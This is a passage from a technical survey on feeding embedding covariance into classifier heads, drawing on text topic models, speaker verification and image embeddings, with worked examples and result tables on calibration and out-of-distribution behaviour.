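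BaCOUn's disagreement score could therefore flag the altered wines, but its confidence rose when it should have fallen. Dropout's total entropy rose from 0.42 to 0.50, equivalent to a drop in confidence from about 85% to 80%. Guénais and colleagues count this against dropout because much of its uncertainty appeared as ambiguity between the classes in a region where the classes don't overlap. Still, dropout's predictions on these wines were safer for someone who acts on confidence alone.

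## Text and speech classifiers that receive the embedding's covariance

The last-layer method gives the head uncertain weights and a single vector for each input, whereas researchers in speech and text processing have mostly used heads with fixed weights that receive a covariance along with each embedding. They include the covariance because documents and recordings vary greatly in length, and the embeddings of short ones are less certain.

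### How a document gets a Gaussian embedding

Kesiraju, Plchot and colleagues (2019), in *Learning document embeddings along with their uncertainties*, developed a version of this approach for text. Their Bayesian subspace multinomial model ignores word order and treats a document as a list of word counts. It assumes that every document came about in three steps:

1. Draw the embedding z from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/λ in every coordinate. This is the prior.
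2. Turn the embedding into a probability for every word in the vocabulary, θ = softmax(m + Tz). The list m holds a baseline score for each word, and each row of the matrix T holds the effect of the embedding on one word. If "goalkeeper" has a large positive entry for the first coordinate, documents with a high first coordinate contain that word more often.
3. Draw the document's N words independently with these probabilities.

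In practice, the word counts x are known and the embedding isn't, so the model has to run backwards. Bayes' rule gives the posterior over z, but the softmax leaves it without a closed form. Kesiraju and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian q that has mean u and a diagonal covariance C, and adjust both to maximise

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term, an expectation over z drawn from q, is high if the plausible embeddings predict the document's words well. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from the prior. Training also uses this objective to fit m and T, with a penalty that sets many entries of T to zero. For a new document, m and T stay fixed, and an optimiser adjusts only u and C. Neither step uses topic labels.

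At the optimum, the variance of coordinate k has a simple form:

Cₖ = 1 / (λ + N · Vₖ)

Vₖ measures how much the entries in column k of T vary across the words that the model expects in this document. Each word therefore acts like one of the independent measurements in the earlier image example, so longer documents get a smaller variance. Kesiraju and colleagues plotted the total variance for documents from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online forum messages, and found that it correlated strongly with document length.

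A text's length is a poor guide to how unfamiliar it is. If a classifier was trained only on hockey and motorcycles, a long article about cookery still gets a narrow Gaussian, while a two-line message about hockey gets a wide one. Text in an unknown language is a partial exception. The model doesn't count words outside its vocabulary, so the text is effectively very short and its variance returns towards the prior value of 1/λ.

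### Adding the covariance to the classifier

An ordinary Gaussian linear classifier assumes that the embeddings of each topic form a Gaussian cloud. Every topic has its own mean μₖ, and all topics share a covariance W. The Gaussian linear classifier with uncertainty, which Kesiraju and colleagues place on top of their document model, adds a term for the error in the embedding:

u = μₖ + (deviation within the topic) + (error in the embedding)

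The deviation has covariance W and the error has the document's own covariance C. Because the two are independent Gaussians, their covariances add:

p(u | topic k) = N(u; μₖ, W + C)

Training has to find the means and W while allowing for a different C in every document. It alternates between two steps, as expectation-maximisation algorithms do. With a single coordinate, the first step estimates the error in each training document as

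(u − μₖ) · C / (C + W)

and the second step subtracts these errors and recomputes the means and W. Suppose the current topic mean is 1, W is 0.25 and a document has an embedding mean of 3. If C is 3.75, the estimated error is 1.875, so the document counts as if it were at 1.125. If C is 0.05, it counts as if it were at 2.67. Short documents therefore move the topic means less than long ones do.

For prediction, the classifier applies Bayes' rule to the widened Gaussians. Take two equally common topics with means +1 and −1 and W = 0.25. The log odds in favour of the first topic are

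[(u + 1)² − (u − 1)²] / (2(W + C)) = 2u / (W + C)

| Embedding mean u | Embedding variance C | Log odds | Probability of the first topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 0.9997 |
| 1 | 3.75 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 3.75 | 10 | 0.99995 |

The variance lowers confidence substantially for an embedding at the topic's centre, but an embedding at 20 still gets a probability above 0.9999. Both topics have the same total variance W + C, so the u² terms cancel and the log odds are linear in u. A fixed C only reduces the slope, here by a factor of 16, so, like temperature scaling, it can't stop confidence from approaching 1 far from both topics.

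An embedding at 20 lies 9.5 standard deviations from the nearer topic mean, even after the widening, so its density is tiny under both topics, roughly proportional to e⁻⁴⁵ and e⁻⁵⁵. Bayes' rule uses only the ratio of these densities, e¹⁰, so the resulting topic probabilities don't reflect that the document fits neither topic.

The log odds would stop growing only if C grew in proportion to u. A classifier that averages the sigmoid would need C to grow quadratically, but this one needs less growth because it averages the density of each topic before applying Bayes' rule. (Averaging the probabilities instead would give about 0.70 in the second row.) The document model can't meet even this weaker requirement, since its variance never exceeds 1/λ. This doesn't show how often real documents produce such extreme means, though the prior makes them less likely by pulling every embedding towards zero.

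### Results on familiar documents

Kesiraju and colleagues tested the classifier on 20 Newsgroups, which has 7,532 test messages on 20 topics, and on Fisher, a collection of telephone conversations on 40 topics. Each of Fisher's 2,744 test documents is one side of a call. The two Gaussian classifiers in the table use the same document model and differ only in whether they receive the covariance. Each cell gives accuracy, then cross-entropy.

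| Classifier | Fisher, manual transcripts | Fisher, automatic transcripts | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, means only | 89.47% / 1.05 | 87.23% / 1.46 | 83.22% / 1.28 |
| Gaussian, with covariance | 89.54% / 0.68 | 87.54% / 0.77 | 82.81% / 0.79 |
| Logistic regression, means only | 89.91% / 0.89 | 88.23% / 0.95 | 84.65% / 0.53 |

The covariance changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so nearly all of the improvement in cross-entropy came from better probabilities. On the manual transcripts, the means-only classifier got 10.5% of documents wrong and was overconfident about them. If those errors accounted for its whole loss, it typically gave the correct topic a probability of about 1 in 20,000. The same rough calculation gives about 1 in 700 for the classifier that received the covariance.

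Giving the classifier the covariance also lowered cross-entropy with a different document model, a neural network that outputs a mean and a variance for each document. Cross-entropy fell from 1.25 to 0.93 on the manual transcripts, from 1.22 to 0.97 on the automatic ones and from 1.65 to 0.88 on 20 Newsgroups, but accuracy dropped by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

However, on all three test sets, a classifier that ignores embedding uncertainty had lower cross-entropy than any that propagates it. On 20 Newsgroups, logistic regression on the means alone reached 0.53. On both versions of Fisher, a pretrained language model that Kesiraju and colleagues fine-tuned for the task reached 0.50, but its accuracy was one to three points below that of the Gaussian classifier with covariance.

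Using the covariance therefore seems to have corrected the Gaussian classifier's probabilities, which were much too extreme on ordinary documents. Some of the improvement may not depend on knowing which documents are uncertain, because adding any positive C softens every prediction. The comparison doesn't include a means-only classifier with temperature scaling, which would have separated the two effects. All the test documents came from the same collections as the training documents, so the results don't show what happens on unfamiliar topics.

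### Training in one language and testing in another

Kesiraju, Sagar and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Multilingual Document Model for Zero-shot Topic Identification and Discovery*, tested the same idea under a real shift, from one language to another. Their model gives each language its own m and T but places all languages in one embedding space. It learns from translated texts, assuming that a document and its translation have the same embedding. A classifier trained on labelled documents in one language can then predict topics in another for which it has seen no labels.

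The first test used news stories on four topics in eight languages, with about 1,000 training documents per language. The second used Indian news articles on two topics in nine languages. The table gives average accuracy over all training languages.

| Classifier | Eight languages: other language | Eight languages: same language | Indian languages: other language | Indian languages: same language |
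|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, means only | 61.27% | 83.70% | 66.98% | 73.48% |
| Gaussian, covariance in training and prediction | 70.06% | 85.30% | 93.82% | 96.67% |
| Gaussian, covariance in prediction only | 70.16% | 86.05% | 94.18% | 97.03% |
| Logistic regression, means only | 66.94% | 86.35% | 92.28% | 96.44% |
| Logistic regression, covariance in training and prediction | 69.04% | 86.08% | 93.34% | 96.80% |

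On the eight languages, the covariance raised the Gaussian classifier's accuracy by 8.8 points across languages but by 1.6 points within a language. Using the covariance only at prediction worked just as well, so a developer could add it to a classifier that is already trained. Logistic regression, which approximates the average with random samples of the embedding, gained 2.1 points across languages and lost a little accuracy within a language.

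With several coordinates, the covariance can change the predicted topic, which it could never do in the one-coordinate example, because it reduces the weight of uncertain coordinates relative to the others. Suppose the topic means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), W is 0.25 in each coordinate, and a document has its embedding mean at (1, −1.5). Without embedding variance, the two coordinates contribute 8 and −12 to the log odds, so the classifier predicts the second topic. If the second coordinate has an embedding variance of 3.75, its contribution shrinks to −0.75 and the classifier predicts the first topic. This reweighting could help across languages if the coordinates that transfer badly also have large variance.

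The much larger gain on the Indian languages probably has a different cause. The embeddings have 256 coordinates, but the training sets for Gujarati, Malayalam, Marathi and Punjabi contained only about 70 to 240 documents. A covariance matrix estimated from fewer documents than coordinates has zero variance in some directions, and a Gaussian classifier fails when it divides by that variance. When trained on any of these four languages, the means-only classifier scored 49.5% to 50.9% on the others, which is chance for two topics. When trained on the other five languages, which had more than 460 documents each, it scored 67% to 85%.

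Adding the embedding covariance supplies the missing variance, but adding the same small constant for every document would also do this. The experiments don't include that simpler correction. Logistic regression, which doesn't need to estimate a covariance matrix, reached 92.28% without any embedding uncertainty.

Using a larger encoder improved accuracy more than propagating uncertainty did. Logistic regression on point-estimate embeddings from LaBSE, a multilingual network trained on billions of sentences, reached 79.13% accuracy across the eight languages. Kesiraju and colleagues report only accuracy for these tests, so it is unknown whether confidence fell along with accuracy when the language changed. The documents were labelled, so cross-entropy or calibration error could have shown this.

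### Short recordings

Propagating embedding covariance began in speech research, and the document model borrows its structure from that work. An i-vector is an embedding that a Gaussian model infers from a recording, along with a posterior covariance. Standard recognisers kept the posterior mean and discarded the covariance. *PLDA for speaker verification with utterances of arbitrary duration* (Kenny, Stafylakis and colleagues, 2013) and *Probabilistic Linear Discriminant Analysis Of I-Vector Posterior Distributions* (Cumani, Plchot and Laface) passed the covariance on to the head.

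In both cases, the task is to decide whether two recordings come from the same person (speaker verification). The usual head for i-vectors, probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA), assumes that true embeddings vary between speakers with covariance B, and that recordings of one speaker vary around that speaker's true embedding with covariance W. It scores a pair by the log of the ratio between the embeddings' likelihood if they share a speaker and their likelihood if they don't. Propagating the embedding's covariance C replaces W with W + C, with a separate C for each recording.

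In one dimension, let B = 1 and W = 0.25. Two recordings at +1 score 0.87, or odds of 2.4 to 1 that they share a speaker, and recordings at +1 and −1 score −2.69, or odds of about 15 to 1 against. If both recordings have an embedding variance of 3.75, the scores shrink to 0.05 and −0.03, so they provide almost no evidence either way. But as with documents, a fixed variance doesn't prevent overconfidence far from the training data. Two recordings at +20 with the same variance score 13.4, or odds of more than 600,000 to 1. Many systems rescale embeddings to a similar length, which largely prevents such extreme values.

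Cumani and colleagues tested their version on short pieces cut at random from telephone conversations. It lowered the equal error rate by up to 13% relative to standard PLDA. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects equally often. Accuracy on long recordings stayed the same, as expected when the covariance is close to zero.

In *Exploiting i–vector posterior covariances for short–duration language recognition*, Cumani, Plchot and Fér extended the same approach to recognising which language someone is speaking, by adding the covariance to a classifier for short recordings. Kesiraju and colleagues name this work and Kenny's as the inspiration for their topic classifier. Brümmer and Swart (2017) proposed another way to propagate the same uncertainty in *Language-depedent I-Vectors for LRE15*. Giving each recording its own covariance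 makes scoring slower. *Speaker Recognition with Random Digit Strings Using Uncertainty Normalized HMM-based i-vectors* (2019) describes a shortcut that groups recordings by reliability and uses one representative covariance for each group.

### Covariance from neural speaker encoders

Neural encoders have since replaced i-vectors in most of this work, and a design called the xi-vector restores the covariance. The encoder splits a recording into short frames. For frame t it outputs a vector zₜ and a precision Lₜ, which is the inverse of a variance. It then combines the frames by Bayes' rule:

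L = L_prior + Σₜ Lₜ
mean = (L_prior · z_prior + Σₜ Lₜ zₜ) / L

The result has covariance 1/L, which shrinks as frames accumulate. Unlike the number of words in a document, the precisions are trained outputs of the network and can respond to sound quality. *U3-xi* (2026) plots them at different noise levels and concludes that they reflect speech quality. The xi-vector combines a learned variance for each frame with an inferred posterior for the whole recording.

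Wang, Lee and Liu (2023), in *Incorporating Uncertainty from Speaker Embedding Estimation to Speaker Verification*, carried this covariance through the encoder's remaining layers and into PLDA. They trained on VoxCeleb2, a large collection of celebrity recordings, and tested on three other collections, including VoxCeleb1, which is the most similar to the training data, and CNCeleb, a collection of Chinese recordings that differs in language and speaking style. The table compares the full system with PLDA that rescales embedding lengths but ignores the covariance.

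| Test set | Equal error rate | Detection cost |
|---|---|---|
| VoxCeleb1, original pairs | 1.23% → 1.01% | 0.141 → 0.124 |
| VoxCeleb1, hard pairs | 2.43% → 2.18% | 0.235 → 0.224 |
| Speakers in the Wild | 1.65% → 1.59% | 0.170 → 0.167 |
| CNCeleb | 12.63% → 10.16% | 0.630 → 0.608 |
| CNCeleb, without re-centring | 15.04% → 11.57% | 0.676 → 0.686 |

The detection cost assumes that only 1% of pairs share a speaker. It is the rate of wrong rejections plus 99 times the rate of wrong acceptances, at the best possible threshold. A system that rejects every pair has a detection cost of 1, so a useful system must have a lower one. Both measures use a threshold chosen after the scores are known, so neither tests whether the scores correspond to correct probabilities.

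Wang and colleagues report reductions in equal error rate of up to 41.3%, but that figure compares CNCeleb results with a PLDA system that doesn't rescale embeddings. Against the rescaled system in the table, the reduction is about 20%, which is still substantial on recordings that differ from the training data. Re-centring shifts the embeddings using sample recordings from the new collection. Without it, the equal error rate also fell, but the detection cost rose slightly.

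### When uncertainty makes scores larger

Many current systems use cosine similarity instead of PLDA, because it needs no training. Wang and Lee (2024), in *Cosine Scoring with Uncertainty for Neural Speaker Embedding*, added the covariance to its denominator. For two recordings with embedding means a and b, covariances Cₐ and C_b, and d coordinates, the score is

aᵀb / ( √(aᵀ(I + Cₐ/d)⁻¹a) · √(bᵀ(I + C_b/d)⁻¹b) )

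With zero covariance, this score is the ordinary cosine. Including the covariance lowered the equal error rate by 8.5% and the detection cost by 9.8% on average, but the largest improvements were on VoxCeleb1. On Speakers in the Wild, the equal error rate fell only from 1.75% to 1.72%.

The formula has the opposite effect from the averaging in PLDA. A larger covariance shrinks the denominator and moves the score away from zero. If C/d is 3 in every coordinate for both recordings, each square root halves and a cosine of 0.2 becomes a score of 0.8. Li and Lee (2026), in *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Back-End for Speaker Verification*, reuse the same scaling factors in a later step and describe the effect there as "scale compensation rather than confidence averaging". The idea is plausible for familiar conditions, because noise probably lowers the cosine between two recordings of the same person,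 and raising the scores of noisy pairs lets one threshold serve both noisy and clean recordings. But a pair of very uncertain recordings can then score higher than a pair of clean ones.

Within the training domain, this kind of scoring gives consistent but modest gains. *Xi+* (Li, Lee et al., 2025) trained the embedding's standard deviation to match its distance from the average embedding of the same speaker. Using the covariance in scoring then lowered the equal error rate from 0.984% to 0.899% on the original VoxCeleb1 pairs and from 12.2% to 11.7% on a harder evaluation set. The detection cost changed little on VoxCeleb1, improving on one list of pairs and worsening slightly on the other two.

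Other information can provide part of the covariance's benefit. Li and Lee propagated the covariance through all three stages of a verification system: scoring, normalisation against other speakers, and calibration. With cosine scoring alone, using the covariance reduced the equal error rate on the original VoxCeleb1 pairs by 10%. With all three stages, it reduced the rate by only 2%, from 0.766% to 0.750%. On two other lists of pairs, the reductions shrank from 8% and 7% to about 4%. The conventional calibration stage already uses each recording's duration and the length of its embedding, which probably carry much of the same information. The gains shrank less with a second encoder, and with both encoders the complete system did better on every measure when it used the covariance. All of these tests used VoxCeleb1.

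Li, Xiao and Lee (2026), in *Towards Robust Uncertainty-Aware Speaker Modeling*, tested the cosine method outside its training domain. They trained six encoders on VoxCeleb2 with different losses and tested them on CNCeleb, with and without the covariance in the score. Including the covariance lowered the equal error rate but raised the detection cost for all six encoders. For one of them, the equal error rate fell from 12.9% to 9.2% while the detection cost rose from 0.564 to 1.000, which is no better than rejecting everyone. The covariance had improved both measures for the same encoder on the original VoxCeleb1 pairs.

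The scaling factors could explain this split. The detection cost penalises wrong acceptances heavily, so it depends mainly on the highest-scoring pairs of different speakers. If some unfamiliar recordings have a very large variance, multiplying their scores can push a few different-speaker pairs to the top of the ranking, even if the ranking improves on average. Li and colleagues attribute the problem more generally to uncertainty estimates that become unreliable when recording conditions change.

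Some evidence suggests that the variance rises under unfamiliar conditions. Wang and Lee plotted it against duration and found that, at equal duration, recordings from Speakers in the Wild had a higher variance than those from VoxCeleb1. They suggest that this may reflect a mismatch with the training data. A head could use the higher variance to lower its confidence, but the cosine formula uses it to increase the score.

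Li and colleagues partly corrected the detection cost using unlabelled recordings from CNCeleb. They trained only the part of the encoder that estimates uncertainty, moving the variances of the new recordings towards the distribution seen on the training set. For the encoder they adapted, the detection cost with covariance scoring fell from 0.624 to 0.526, while the equal error rate rose from 10.6% to 11.7%. The adaptation makes the scores more usable in the new domain by giving unfamiliar recordings about the same variance as familiar ones, but this makes the variance less useful for recognising unfamiliar recordings.

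## Tests on unfamiliar and corrupted images

A document's embedding variance depends mostly on its length. For an image, the closest equivalent is how much of the content is visible. A blurred or partly covered photograph should get an embedding with high variance. A sharp photograph of something absent from the training data should too, because propagating embedding uncertainty can lower the classifier's confidence only if the variance is high. Researchers can test these cases separately by covering part of a familiar image or by substituting a sharp image from another dataset.

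### Learned variance on partly hidden digits

Oh, Murphy and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Uncertainty with Hedged Instance Embedding*, trained an encoder to output a Gaussian for each image, with a mean and a variance for every coordinate. Training doesn't use a classifier. The encoder learns to tell whether two images belong to the same class, and the probability of a match depends on the distance between two embeddings:

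p(match) = σ(b − a‖z₁ − z₂‖)

Training also sets the numbers a and b, where a is positive. The method draws eight samples from each of two Gaussians and averages this probability over the 64 pairs.

The encoder learns to output a variance because doing so can reduce the loss on ambiguous images. Suppose an image shows a two-digit number whose second digit is clearly a 7 and whose first digit, mostly hidden, could be a 1 or a 4. Suppose also that a = 2, b = 4, and clean images of 17 and 47 have embeddings 4 units apart. If the encoder places the ambiguous image exactly on the 17s, it matches a clean 17 with probability 0.982 and a clean 47 with probability 0.018. If half of all such images are really 47s, the average cross-entropy on matching pairs is 2.02. Splitting the embedding's probability equally between the two clusters makes both match probabilities 0.5 and reduces the cross-entropy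 to 0.69. A single point halfway between the clusters would do equally well on these pairs, but another number might already occupy that position.

The same formula gives an uncertainty score called self-mismatch, the probability that two independent samples from one image's embedding don't match. The score is 0.018 for an embedding with no spread and 0.5 for the one divided between 17 and 47.

Oh and colleagues tested the method on images of two or three MNIST digits side by side, where each combination of digits is a class. During training, they covered a random rectangle on 20% of the digits. To classify a clean test image, they looked up its five nearest neighbours in a gallery of labelled images, which were either all clean or all partly covered. The baseline was a point embedding trained with the same match probability. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy of the point embedding,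 then of the Gaussian embedding.

| Digits per image | Embedding coordinates | Clean gallery | Partly covered gallery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 87.1% → 87.9% | 58.3% → 76.0% |
| 2 | 3 | 94.2% → 95.3% | 87.4% → 90.9% |
| 3 | 2 | 55.4% → 59.1% | 27.4% → 35.0% |
| 3 | 3 | 79.5% → 77.0% | 52.2% → 55.5% |
| 3 | 4 | 91.4% → 91.7% | 80.3% → 81.6% |

The variance helped most when the gallery images were partly covered and the embedding had only two coordinates. However, adding a coordinate to the point embedding improved accuracy more than adding variances did. A Gaussian embedding with two coordinates stores four numbers (two means and two variances), as many as a point embedding with four coordinates. On three-digit images with a partly covered gallery, the Gaussian embedding reached 35.0% accuracy, while the point embedding reached 80.3%. Much of the gain from variances therefore seems to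 arise because the small embeddings have little room for up to 1,000 classes.

Self-mismatch predicted fairly well which images the method would get wrong. Oh and colleagues sorted the test images into 20 bins by this score and used Kendall's tau to compare the order with the accuracy in each bin. Here tau is 1 if accuracy falls with each increase in self-mismatch and about 0 if there is no relation. For single Gaussians with two or three coordinates, tau was between 0.71 and 0.76 on clean images and between 0.47 and 0.67 on covered ones, so the score does more than detect the black rectangles. A simpler score, the distance from a point embedding to its nearest neighbour, predicted errors poorly.

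Labels alone don't determine how wide the embeddings should be, so these results also depend on the weight the developer gives to a penalty in the training loss that pulls every embedding towards a standard Gaussian. Oh and colleagues set this weight to 0.0001. Without the penalty, tau for three-digit images with three-coordinate embeddings was −0.08 on clean images and 0.18 on covered ones, compared with 0.69 and 0.55 with it. If the weight is too small, the Gaussians shrink to points, and if it is too large, every image gets nearly the same wide Gaussian.

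In a test on real photographs, the encoder learned to recognise individual cats and dogs from nearly a million pictures of 117,913 pets. The photographs weren't artificially covered, because partly hidden animals, varied lighting and different poses already made them ambiguous enough. The correlation between uncertainty and accuracy was 0.995, but it was again calculated across bins of images, so it doesn't mean that the uncertainty score was reliable for every photograph.

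Oh and colleagues report that, in preliminary experiments, self-mismatch detected covered digits well but worked less well for classes absent from training. Their example of a new class is an unseen combination of familiar digits. An encoder that has learned to read each digit separately can embed the number 54 correctly without having seen it, and a narrow embedding is then justified. A classifier that doesn't have 54 among its classes would still give a wrong answer, and the embedding's variance would not reduce its confidence, because that variance measures uncertainty about the embedding, not about the class.

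### What a learned variance responds to

*Stochastic Prototype Embeddings* (Scott, Ridgeway and Mozer, 2019) develops a related method for few-shot classification, in which a classifier has to recognise new classes from one or a few labelled examples. The classifier compares a new image with each class's prototype, a central point in embedding space. An ordinary prototype is the average of the examples' embeddings. With Gaussian embeddings, it becomes a weighted average, in which each example's weight is the inverse of the sum of its variance and a learned constant.

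In a single coordinate, a clean image might have its embedding at 1 and a partly covered image of the same class at 4, with variances, including the constant, of 0.1 and 0.9. The plain average is 2.5. Weighting each embedding by the inverse of its variance gives weights of 10 and 1.11 and an average of 1.3, close to the clean image. To classify a new image, the method averages the class probabilities over samples from that image's own Gaussian.

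To test these two uses of uncertainty separately, Scott and colleagues covered part of either the labelled examples or the new images in Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. The baseline was the same type of network with point embeddings, and all embeddings had two coordinates.

| Covered images | Accuracy, point → Gaussian | With 1 example of 20 classes | With 5 examples of 20 classes |
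|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% → 66.1% | 45.0% → 49.7% | 55.9% → 55.3% |
| Labelled examples | 42.8% → 48.0% | 23.6% → 25.6% | 31.7% → 41.6% |
| New images | 37.1% → 37.4% | 21.7% → 22.8% | 25.6% → 26.8% |

The second column averages over these two tasks and two easier ones with five classes. The largest gain came with five partly covered examples, where the weighted average can give the worst ones less influence. When the new image was covered instead of the examples, propagating its uncertainty raised accuracy by only 0.3 points on average. The probabilities may still have improved, but Scott and colleagues report only accuracy. With 64 coordinates, both methods came close to perfect accuracy and the difference largely disappeared.

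A test on artificial images shows more directly what affects the variance. Each image contained an L whose colour and orientation determined which of four classes it belonged to. The variance was largest halfway between two classes. Adding noise to the colour of each pixel increased the variance in the colour coordinate but not in the orientation coordinate. Shortening the legs of the L, which makes both properties harder to see, increased the variance in both coordinates.

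The training data included images like the noisy and shortened shapes that Scott and colleagues describe as out-of-distribution inputs. Of the training images, 15% had the same kind of colour noise, and the training shapes had leg lengths between 10% and 98% of the original. The network could therefore learn from correctly labelled examples how wide an embedding such images needed. The test shows that a learned variance can separate one kind of degradation from another, but not that it rises for kinds of images absent from training.

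The method also generalized to unseen two-digit numbers. In a two-dimensional embedding, the first digit determined one coordinate and the second digit the other, and new combinations fell into the correct gaps in this grid. On clean images, average accuracy was 86.9% for unseen numbers and 89.1% for familiar ones, compared with 82.7% and 83.9% for hedged instance embeddings. This supports the explanation that a narrow embedding can be justified for a new combination of familiar parts.

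### Variances that fall for ambiguous images

The clearest evidence that a learned variance may not measure uncertainty comes from contrastive learning, which trains an encoder without labels. A common method, SimCLR, makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. It pulls the embeddings of the two copies together and pushes those of different photographs apart. *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (Jeong, Kim and Hero, 2025) replaced each embedding with a 128-dimensional Gaussian, drew a sample from it and rescaled the sample to length 1. It also added a penalty that keeps each Gaussian close to a standard one.

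The change had mixed effects on accuracy. A linear classifier on the embeddings improved from 78.4% to 81.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.6% to 54.6% on CIFAR-100, but fell from 39.0% to 37.7% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. With a version of the method that uses labels, accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet fell from 57.6% to 48.3%. The classifier received only the means, so these results show the effect of the new training on the encoder, not the effect of propagating uncertainty.

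Jeong and colleagues then compared each CIFAR-10 image's variance with how much people disagreed about its label. The variance was smaller for images that people found ambiguous and larger for typical members of a class. One sentence in the paper's appendix states the opposite, but the plotted trends and the rest of the text support this result. A head that propagated these variances would reduce its confidence more for an ordinary horse than for an animal that might be a cat or a dog.

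The differences between classes were modest. The reported determinants of the average covariances imply that a typical coordinate's variance was about 10% larger for horses than for cats. Jeong and colleagues suggest that a typical image has a broad embedding because it can take up more of its class's region.

Rescaling the samples to length 1 may also contribute, because then only their direction matters. How much the direction varies depends on the standard deviation relative to the length of the mean. A standard deviation of 0.2 with a mean of length 2 gives a variation of about 6 degrees, while a smaller standard deviation of 0.15 with a mean of length 1 gives about 9 degrees. Cats and dogs had shorter means and smaller covariances than most other classes, so the covariance alone may give the wrong ranking.

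Jeong and colleagues applied an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 photographs to SVHN house numbers. The means and covariances were similar on average for the two datasets, but varied much more among the house numbers. Propagating these covariances should therefore not generally make a head less confident on house numbers. The extra variation might still help a detector that flags unusually high or low values, but they don't report an AUROC.

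The new training reduced a different kind of collapse, in which all embeddings lie close to a few directions. On CIFAR-100, it nearly doubled the number of directions that the embeddings used substantially. But separating familiar photographs along more directions doesn't guarantee that house numbers get unusual embeddings. The encoder computes the mean and the variance from the same internal features, so if those features don't distinguish a house number from a familiar photograph, neither output can. Feature collapse therefore limits a learned variance, as it does a density or a head with uncertain weights.

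In all three methods, the variance rose for images with hidden or noisy content when the training set included such images and the loss rewarded wider embeddings for them. There was no reliable increase in any of the experiments for sharp images of something new.

### Encoders with uncertain weights

An encoder with uncertain weights also gives each image a distribution of embeddings. There is better reason to expect this distribution to be wide for unfamiliar images, since weight settings that agree on the training data may disagree elsewhere. *Probabilistic Neighbourhood Component Analysis* (Mallick, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2020) used this idea for classifiers with very little training data.

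Neighbourhood component analysis classifies an image by its similarity to every training image. The similarity between two embeddings is exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²), and the probability of a class is its members' share of the total similarity. The probabilistic version extends this by keeping a set of encoders with different weights and averaging the similarity over all pairs of encoders, one for each image.

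As in the Gaussian topic classifier, the averaging comes before the division by the total, so uncertainty has a stronger effect than in a linear head. Take a single coordinate with one training image per class, at +1 and −1, and a new image whose embedding has mean u and variance s². The log odds for the first class are

4u / (1 + 2s²)

With a point estimate (s² = 0), the log-odds grow without limit, so the classifier becomes certain far from the training data. If weight uncertainty makes the representation's variance s² grow with the square of the distance u, such as s² = u²/4, confidence falls from 0.935 at u = 2 to 0.687 at u = 10 and 0.520 at u = 100. Under the same growth, a sigmoid head's confidence would level off above 0.5. These figures assume a complete Gaussian distribution over representations. With a fixed number of encoders, the one that places the image closest to the training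 data eventually dominates the average, and confidence can rise again.

Mallick and colleagues trained on random sets of 100 MNIST digits and compared their probabilistic method with an ordinary network, a Bayesian network, an ensemble of networks and ordinary neighbourhood component analysis. On notMNIST, a dataset of letters in many typefaces, their method made far fewer highly confident predictions than the others. It was also generally less confident on digits rotated by 60 degrees, which every method classified correctly only 17% to 20% of the time. Increasing the training set to 400 digits changed its behaviour little, while the other methods were most overconfident with the smallest sets.

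On ordinary test digits, the method's accuracy was 67%, compared with 75% for the ordinary network and 76% for the ensemble. The plots show confidence only for shifted and unfamiliar images, so it is unclear how much the method lowers confidence on familiar digits. An AUROC would have helped to show whether the method detects unfamiliar images or simply lowers confidence on all images.

The second task was to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Mallick and colleagues trained each method on 275 X-rays of patients with COVID-19 and 76 of other people, using features from a network pretrained to classify ordinary photographs. On X-rays of shoulders and hands, their own method again made significantly fewer highly confident predictions. On chest X-rays from a different source, the Bayesian network made slightly fewer than theirs.

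All five classifiers were weak, which limits what this task can show. On held-out images from the original collection, their accuracy was between 77% and 82%, but always answering "COVID-19" would have given 78%. On the second source, their accuracy was between 37% and 44%, while always answering "no COVID-19" would have given 69%. Lower confidence is welcome from such weak classifiers, but it would also be appropriate on many of the chest X-rays.

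### Measuring the spread of dropout embeddings

A network with dropout switched on at test time also produces a different embedding on each run. In *Out of Distribution Data Detection Using Dropout Bayesian Neural Networks*, Nguyen, Lu and colleagues (2022) ran each image through such a network 32 times. For each layer, they measured uncertainty as the largest distance between any two of the image's embeddings.

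In the first tests, a small convolutional network trained on MNIST to 98.85% accuracy gave notMNIST letters a smaller spread than digits, measured by Euclidean distance in the last layer. This was the reverse of the intended result. Training ten times longer made the letters' spread larger, but the two groups still overlapped considerably. Limiting how much each layer could stretch distances made the behaviour consistent but wrong, since the letters again had the smaller spread.

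The reason is that Euclidean distance depends on the lengths of two embeddings as well as the angle θ between them:

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2‖u‖‖v‖ cos θ

Unfamiliar images tend to have shorter embeddings, as Pearce and colleagues also found. Suppose two runs on a digit give embeddings of length 10 that differ by 20 degrees, while two runs on a letter give embeddings of length 3 that differ by 60 degrees. The Euclidean distance is larger for the digit (3.5) than for the letter (3.0), even though the letter's embeddings differ much more in direction. Cosine distance, 1 − cos θ, ignores length and is 0.06 for the digit and 0.50 for the letter.

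With cosine distance, the letters had a larger spread than the digits in the same network, and the two groups were easier to separate. Nguyen and colleagues also found that Euclidean spread varied with embedding length in almost the same way for both groups, so it added little information beyond length.

A small Euclidean spread is less of a problem for a head that propagates the samples than for a detector. If the last layer's logit vectors vary less under dropout because they are all shorter, their shorter length already lowers confidence. Some of the cosine spread in that layer may be unrelated to the prediction, because adding the same constant to every logit changes the angle between two logit vectors but not the class probabilities.

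Nguyen and colleagues tested whether cosine spread improves detection by training a second classifier to separate digits from one unfamiliar dataset, then testing it on two others. The classifier received either three standard scores from the dropout network (entropy, mutual information and confidence) or those scores plus the cosine spread of every layer. The three unfamiliar datasets were notMNIST, photographs of clothing and handwritten Japanese characters.

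| Detector trained on, tested on | Examples per group | AUROC, standard scores | AUROC with cosine spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese characters, clothing | 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Clothing, letters | 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
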